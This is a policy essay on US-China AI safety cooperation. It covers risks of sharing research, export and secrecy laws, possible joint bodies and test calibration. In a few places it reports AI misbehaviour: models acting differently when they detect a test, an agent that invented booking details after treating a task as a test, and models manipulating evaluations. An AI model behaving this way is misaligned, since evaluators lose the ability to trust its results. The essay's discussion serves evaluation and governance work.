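Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it both safer and more useful. According to RAND, the same technique could also teach a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

Other work can become dangerous if someone uses it for a different purpose. A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help train a model to attack better. Research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have less access to advanced chips.

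RAND also worries that better safety methods ("seatbelts and brakes") might encourage China to move faster, for example by putting slightly safer but still unreliable AI into weapons. This concern is reasonable, but withholding safety methods is also risky, since China may use unreliable AI anyway.

RAND accepts the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods themselves, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That reply is strongest for unpublished methods, because a joint project cannot reveal methods that are already public. It therefore makes more sense to assess the risk of each kind of work than to treat all safety research as equally risky.

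### Which kinds of research are safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues make this comparison. They consider four risks of working with a rival:

- The work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up or move ahead.
- It could reveal other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

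They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
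| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They can be limited to confirming or refuting a claim both sides already understand, whereas an evaluation can uncover abilities nobody knew about. Bucknall and colleagues compare this limited form of verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Developing the mechanisms together would also give both countries more reason to trust them.

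Inspectors at a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner could secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. They acknowledge that methods for verifying computing use are at an early stage.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting AI incidents or standards for protecting model weights. They carry little risk because they mostly record what participants already know. Politics can still interfere, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

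Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses, so a computer cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Shared testing software reveals less, and safety institutes from different countries have already used the same software in a joint trial. Evaluations are difficult to share mainly because of elicitation (getting a model to show its full capabilities) and the specialist knowledge behind some tests. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues do not think countries should avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

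The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover risks but not benefits. Leaving out benefits matters most for protocols, which look safe partly because they contain little that is new. Many US-Soviet working groups of the 1970s were also fairly safe and achieved very little. Work on verification has a better chance of producing something neither side could produce alone, because neither would trust a device the other had designed in secret.

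In a January 2025 commentary, RAND also favours protocols but would rather avoid technical cooperation altogether, which would rule out joint work on verification. It recommends discussing risk management, incident reporting and red lines for dangerous abilities or behaviour. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so the United States might have something to learn from them.

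RAND also argues that experts should meet now so that they can cooperate later if they need to. Its main precedent is the supposed sharing of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, for which the evidence is weak. Panofsky's experience supports the argument better, since he reached China's weapons scientists through earlier work on a particle collider.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents on problems such as unreliable AI. This is a sensible way to choose topics for discussion, but two governments can describe a problem in the same words and still refuse to share their work on it.

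### What would a shared test reveal?

Suppose the United States and China wanted to compare their tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. What each side learned would depend on whether they shared the results, the questions, the elicitation method or the model itself.

The partner would learn from a score roughly how dangerous a model was, but not how to build one. It might also conclude that the model was worth stealing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends distinguishing a model's underlying harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Without more detail, the partner would have trouble interpreting the score because it could refer to either. The partner also could not check the score. American scientists had the same problem in 1960, when Soviet officials announced the strength of a test explosion without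 giving the details.

The questions would show which parts of the task the testers considered hardest. A marking guide would reveal more, because it would describe good answers. Someone trying to build a dangerous model could use the questions to measure progress. A developer could also train a model to refuse exactly those questions, making it look safer than it was.

Each side would need to know the other's elicitation method to judge its earlier results, because the method would show how hard the other had pushed its models. This information is the most useful for joint calibration, but it is also some of the most sensitive, because methods that bring out a model's full ability on one task may improve its performance on others, including commercial and military ones.

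Access to the model would let the partner repeat the test. Even if the partner could only send questions, it could attempt distillation or look for ways around the safeguards, and a partner with the weights would have the whole model. The model's owner might also learn something from the partner's questions.

Technology could reduce some of these risks. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. They also suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Such a trial could show whether two laboratories test models in the same way, though it would provide less evidence about their biological tests.

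### Legal barriers

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If someone in the United States reveals controlled technology to a foreign national who is not a US permanent resident, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that even a conversation or a look at equipment can transfer controlled technology.

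Research that scientists ordinarily publish is also exempt, much as in Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research. But the exemption does not apply if the researchers accept restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If a joint biological test contained know-how for producing a controlled pathogen, publishing it could help an attacker, but if the researchers kept it secret, they might need a licence to share it.

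In June 2026 the US government applied these controls to AI models themselves. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this step unprecedented. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or releasing them to any foreign person. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Two weeks later the department let approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Both models returned on 1 July.

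The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a company probably does not release its technology by letting someone send questions to a model, because the user never sees the weights or code. Giving someone the weights probably would count as a release. If this is right, Chinese scientists could test an American model remotely without the licence they would need to receive a copy. But the government might reply that distillation makes remote access just as risky. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable American controls are themselves a barrier to international cooperation.

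Congress has also directly restricted scientific cooperation with China. The Wolf Amendment limits NASA's dealings with the country, and the version in a spending bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) also covers the White House science office. Neither may spend the bill's money on bilateral work with China or a Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically authorises it. To be exempt without that authorisation, they must certify, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses "no risk" of transferring information with security or economic implications. They must also certify that it will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses, and give Congress 30 days' notice.

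A similar rule for AI would make joint testing very difficult, because few useful projects are free of risk. The current version does not apply to CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, but the same bill requires the department to tell Congress about every official trip to China and its purpose. The ban also covers only bilateral work, so a project with several countries might be allowed.

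Chinese law creates similar problems. The Data Security Law of 2021 regulates the export of "important data" but leaves local governments and industry regulators to define the term, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). A Chinese laboratory might therefore not know in advance whether it could send its test results abroad. Other data can generally leave China freely, but Geopolitechs notes that export controls and secrecy laws still apply.

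China's secrecy law covers matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests", according to LexisNexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that civil servants must also protect a separate category of "work secrets". An official could therefore have to withhold information about a test even if that information was not a state secret.

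China also controls know-how. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, investors may not use investments abroad to move restricted technology out of the country without permission. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that this includes transferring the technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance or training people. A Chinese company that invested in a joint laboratory overseas might have to comply.

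These laws would slow joint work but need not prevent it. Both countries restrict genetic research with foreigners, and since April 2025 the United States has limited transfers of genomic data to China. Yet *Statistic tells*, a study of Chinese research permits from 2021 to 2024, finds that the United States remained China's main foreign partner in research on human genetic material. Most of those permits predate the American limits, so their effect may not show yet.

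### Would China use talks to gain an advantage?

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter export controls, according to Domino Theory. Senator Richard Blumenthal thinks a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Others in Congress disagree, and Semafor found that opinion did not split strictly along party lines.

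So far there is little sign that talks have won China concessions on chips. American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and Washington tightened the controls in November. It had approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January, but that was months before the two governments announced a dialogue. Future talks could still produce concessions. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider easing chip controls in return for a safety pact, the kind of deal McGuire opposes.

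The fear of theft has some basis. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. As with the Cox report, evidence of theft elsewhere does not show that scientific exchanges caused it. Distillation requires access to a model. A joint test of a frontier model could provide that access, but officials can discuss incident reporting without providing any.

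*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more positive view from former American officials, who said that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing might well share less as a result, a risk the weapons laboratories' programme also faced.

### Is safety a way to contain China?

Many Chinese commentators suspect that AI safety cooperation is a means of containing China. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development, but also said the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping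 its restrictions on chips. The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The suspicion is understandable, since some Americans openly want both safety talks and a larger lead over China. Anthropic argues that the two goals are compatible, because a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before checking them properly. Bessent doubts that China would hold the same talks if it were well ahead. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replies that Anthropic has not explained how deeper safety cooperation would survive harsher restrictions. He expects that portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

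But concern about AI safety is not only an American tactic. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists jointly warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September 2026 that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. These statements suggest that China has its own reasons to take part, though they don't rule out other motives among American officials.

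Thorbecke thinks safety talks should be kept separate from the wider economic contest so that neither side can use them as a bargaining chip. That would help answer both complaints, but the present dialogue would first have to be separated from the trade talks.

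## What could a joint AI safety body look like?

Proposals for joint American and Chinese work on AI range from a merged company that would build the world's best model to two national teams that follow the same written procedure in separate offices. The table compares five designs. Few proposals specify every practical detail, so several entries, especially the hosts and the probable failures, are judgements based on the Cold War cases.

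| Design | Task | Host | Staff | Money | What each side discloses | Closest precedent | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier laboratory | Build the most capable model | Unsettled | Researchers from leading companies in both countries | Both governments | Nearly everything, including weights | None for secret work | Another laboratory overtakes it |
| Shared safety institute | Publishable safety research | A neutral country | International researchers under one director | Both governments, ideally with other funders | Work that scientists would publish anyway | IIASA | A government stops paying, or the research finds no user |
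| International organisation | Shared research or inspection | A neutral city | Permanent secretariat | Dues from many countries | Whatever members agree to declare | IAEA safeguards | The two leading powers stay out or exempt themselves |
| Standing expert group | Agree on test methods and try them out | Alternating, or a third country | Specialists on loan from national bodies | Each side pays its own costs | Methods, harmless tasks and results | Group of Scientific Experts | Officials ignore its work, or its methods go out of date |
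| Separate work under a shared protocol | Run the same tests at home | None needed | National teams | National budgets | The protocol and agreed results | Smallpox laboratories working to a common standard | Neither side can check the other's results |

### A joint frontier laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Goldstein and Salib fear that a country falling behind in AI might attack the leader before the leader's military advantage became permanent. They think disarmament is a poor solution because giving up frontier models would also mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries could have the same best model, and neither would gain a military advantage from it.

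A simple promise to share models would not be credible, since a government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt a version for each country. The governments would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a model is worth much less to a country that can run only a few copies.

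The plan works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other laboratory, but its openness makes this harder. Goldstein and Salib want American and Chinese researchers to share ideas. Those researchers could take the ideas home to a secret national project, which would then need only a small improvement to pull ahead. Private competitors could also overtake the joint laboratory unless both governments restrained them. An equal split of computing power would also require the United States to loosen its chip restrictions considerably.

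No Cold War body shared secret work of this value. The United States and China are among the members paying for ITER, an expensive fusion machine, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule. A frontier laboratory delayed by even a fraction of that time would lose the lead that the plan depends on.

### A shared safety institute

In a more modest proposal in The National Interest, De Luca-Baratta suggests that the United States and China jointly fund an International AI Safety Institute staffed by leading researchers from around the world. Officials would set priorities with expert advice, but scientists would have broad freedom to choose their methods. De Luca-Baratta argues that the institute would require little trust, because most research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) already appears in scientific journals.

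Like IIASA, such an institute could probably survive a crisis if it had several funders. It would do more useful research if it took on a few questions that testers or regulators already need answered. It would struggle to study the best American models, because it would not have their weights.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries commit to publishing their latest work on alignment and on controlling models. The think tank argues that a country that keeps a better control method secret only makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. The United States might benefit even if it published unilaterally, provided Chinese developers used the methods in models they released worldwide. This is a good argument for publishing methods that only make a model safer, but a weaker one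 for publishing methods that also make it more capable.

De Luca-Baratta also offers a fallback, in which each country funds safety research at home and the researchers meet once a year. This would be easy to start, but it closely resembles the US-Soviet working groups of the 1970s, many of which produced little.

### An international organisation

People who propose a "CERN for AI" usually want shared research, while those who propose an "IAEA for AI" want inspection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several plans for international AI projects, including Elliot Jones's plan for a research organisation like CERN. CERN is a poor precedent for a body run by rivals because neither superpower belonged to it.

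*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how an inspectorate could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models together and share information, such as when a company plans to start training a new model. They could later do other safety research and evaluate specialised systems, such as AI tools for designing biological molecules. The paper likens this work to IAEA safeguards.

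The two governments want different things from a joint AI safety body. In May 2026, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China is unlikely to accept American leadership and has launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Euronews summed up the two leaders' November positions in its headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

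The United States and the Soviet Union could support IAEA inspections because these mainly took place in other countries. An AI inspectorate could begin with a similar bargain, since the American and Chinese governments both want to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. But American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so inspectors would miss those models if the two countries exempted themselves.

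### A standing expert group

American and Chinese proposals overlap most on testing methods. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) urged the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare how they organise "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The next day, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published by Tsinghua University, called for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, along with more expert dialogues and better communication about incidents.

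According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television went a little further in a post that raised the idea of "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. The think tank wants a working group of officials, scientists and companies to find out what this would mean, but thinks Washington should consult its allies before agreeing to anything.

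The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is already a group of this kind, but China is not among its ten members. The network has published three joint tests. The United States helped lead the first, but *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the third, does not list it among the nine participants. The third test covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email and databases. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

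The network's way of dividing the work would not suit rivals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests, although both may have preferred other work. If China supplied tasks and the United States ran them, China would have to take the American results on trust. Each side would need to run every test itself, and preferably lead on some of the tasks.

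Finding the right people could be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, let alone negotiating with China about risks. Responsibility is also divided in China. CAISI would be the obvious American member. Its most likely partner is the network of Chinese institutions that *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the China AI Safety and Development Association.

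The 2024 Geneva talks went badly partly because the two delegations were mismatched. Singer reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts in each delegation and leaving export controls and access to American models off the agenda.

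### Separate work under a shared protocol

In the least demanding design, each country runs the same tests at home and reports agreed results, with no shared staff or building. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, where countries pursue a common goal in parallel, rather than collaboration, where they work together. Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without the same laws.

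The commercial rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Neither had to hand over its weights. But both are American companies and could legally use each other's products, which Chinese testers often cannot do.

A protocol could also specify what happens after a worrying result. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible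 and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to deter it.

A protocol does not make cheating detectable. A laboratory in a third country could repeat some of the tests on open models, much as a Dutch institute checked smallpox vaccine, but it would need access to closed models to repeat tests on them.

An expert group and a protocol work well together because the group can update the protocol as models change. The two sides would still need evidence that they are measuring the same thing.

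### A worked example of joint calibration

The numbers in this example are invented. An American team and a Chinese team give the same openly available model the same 200 harmless tasks, such as finding an error in a spreadsheet or booking a trip on a mock website. Each team uses its own prompts, tools and scoring. The American team reports 62 successes, or 31 percent, and the Chinese team reports 88, or 44 percent.

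Chance could explain a small gap, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.048

This is about 4.8 percentage points, and the 13-point gap is 2.7 times as large. If the two methods were equivalent, a gap that big would occur less than once in 100 trials.

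A task that is hard for one team's setup is usually hard for the other's, so the runs are not fully independent. This tends to make the comparison more precise. If the model solved 50 tasks in both runs, 12 only in the American run and 38 only in the Chinese run, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 3.4 points. The teams could also look for the cause of the gap in the 50 tasks where their results differed.

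They now exchange complete records of their runs and change one part of the method at a time.

| Change | American score | Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 44% | 13 points |
| Both use the American scoring rules | 31% | 42% | 11 points |
| The Americans also let the model work for as long as the Chinese do | 39% | 42% | 3 points |
| The Americans also adopt the Chinese prompts | 42% | 42% | None |

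Most of the gap came from the time limit, and neither team had been dishonest. But the matching final scores do not prove that the methods agree, because the teams kept adjusting until the scores were equal. They need to compare the methods again on new tasks.

Showing agreement also takes more data than finding a disagreement. With 200 new tasks and scores near 40 percent, a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of almost 10 points in either direction. To narrow that range to 5 points in either direction, each team would need about 740 tasks, again treating the runs as independent.

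Real tests have produced gaps like these. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes tests of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in late 2024. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in Britain's and 96.4 percent in America's. The three teams shared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

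On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the American team ran it, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. There was no error to correct this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had put more work into their instructions. The teams could explain the gap, but they still had to decide how much elicitation a fair test should include.

South Korea and Singapore found a larger gap with more complicated tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 scenarios in which an agent handled private information, for example while processing a refund. The two institutes used the same models, criteria and scoring model, but each built its own testing system. In the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one model's work was fully correct and safe in 58.3 percent of Singapore's runs and 35 percent of Korea's.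 Each figure comes from 60 runs, but these were ten repeats of six scenarios, so the simple formula above would exaggerate the precision. Even so, friendly governments with a shared plan got very different numbers, so a similar gap between American and Chinese results would be weak evidence of cheating.

### What calibration cannot show

The exercise compares two ways of measuring a model that both sides already have, so even a successful one would not reveal whether either country was hiding a stronger model. A team could also use a good method in the exercise and later use a weaker one on its own closed model, making that model look less dangerous. The other side could catch this only by repeating the test or trusting someone else to repeat it.

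The calibration might not apply to other models or subjects. A method that works on an open model may fail on a closed one, just as a seismic formula from one test site may fail at another. Agreement on spreadsheets also gives little assurance about tests for biological weapons. The two teams could also agree because they made the same mistake. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are in a test. Baek and colleagues saw this occasionally in a flight-booking scenario. In one run, an agent that could not open the booking site treated the task as a test and made up the reservation details.

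Even harmless tasks reveal something about how each side works. Singer would not let either country explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge its testers give models in fields such as biology. The teams could avoid revealing such information by using only published techniques. But the exercise would then calibrate a standard method, and each side's best private method might give quite different results.

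### Which steps should come first?

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official AI talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or in track-two talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic and gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel chose participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion.

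When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics included biological and chemical weapons and the risk from non-state groups. The subjects that most need joint testing are also among the riskiest to share, which makes it hard to decide what to work on first. Officials could discuss these dangers in general terms while the technical teams practise on harmless tasks. Kimmel also suggests starting with low-cost information sharing and then moving on to closer cooperation.

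A sensible order might be:

1. Each government names the people who will staff the incident channel and the technical group. They send test messages through the channel.
2. The technical group agrees on definitions, scoring and methods before anyone runs a test.
3. Both sides calibrate on an open model and repeat the exercise when better models appear.
4. Each side applies the protocol to its own closed models and reports limited results, such as whether a model passed an agreed threshold.
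5. The two sides consider accepting each other's results.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, recommends a similar progression, in which countries first exchange methods and test together, then gradually explore mutual recognition. The planned incident channel would be a start on the first step. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes a light but formal notification system as relatively achievable.

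The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to define a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow AI development. Calibration would have to come before any automatic rule of this kind. Without it, if the governments agreed to pause when a model exceeded 40 percent on a test, the two teams in the example would disagree about whether the same model had done so.

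If the two countries go step by step, AI may advance faster than the talks do. The 2024 pilot took about two months, but the three institutes were already on good terms. American and Chinese teams could save time by preparing the calibration while officials are still arguing about the channel. Verification research could also start early, since it may take years.

### Clauses that could help in a crisis

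A fixed expiry date gives an angry government an easy way to leave, as it did for Reagan in 1982. A joint body's charter could instead continue by default and require members to give a year's written notice before leaving. In a crisis, that year would give supporters time to find new funding or a new member organisation, as IIASA's American supporters did.

The charter should also let technical leaders approve tests and appoint deputies without a meeting of ministers. Otherwise a ban on high-level contacts could paralyse the work, as one did in the 1980s.

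Funding from outside the two governments is the protection with the best historical support. The body could keep a year's costs in reserve and accept funds from foundations or other countries. Adan and colleagues argue that short project grants suit evaluation poorly, because the team may break up and lose its computing power when the project ends. They recommend written, multi-year terms for access to models and computing. Participants would also have the right to publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools they helped build. These terms would let one side continue useful work if the other withdrew.

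A few duties should continue even if the governments suspend everything else. China cut off several dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and it ignored a hotline during the balloon dispute. The World Internet Conference suggests naming specialist contacts for cross-border incidents and setting deadlines for responses. The first deadline could require only a confirmation that the message had arrived, which a duty officer could send without waiting for China's leaders to decide what to say.

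Accusations of spying need their own procedure. The charter could require an accused person to step aside while reviewers examine what that person could have learned from the project. This might not have saved the laboratory programme with China in 1999, but it would have focused attention on the programme's own risks.

Vague promises are especially fragile. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A promise to run an agreed test within 60 days of a major open model's release would be much easier to check.

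The two governments could also promise to keep the body out of disputes over tariffs and chips. Singer opposes any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. But either government could break such a promise to punish the other, and no clause can stop a member from leaving. A more practical protection is to make the body cheap to run and give officials in both capitals a reason to want its results. China Focus proposes briefing policymakers regularly and moving researchers into government, which could help give officials that reason.

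Finally, the charter should include a rule for closing the body. If the body completes no joint test for 18 months, the charter could require its members to vote on whether to renew it or shut it down. This might end a body that would have recovered after a crisis, so members should be able to extend the deadline once.
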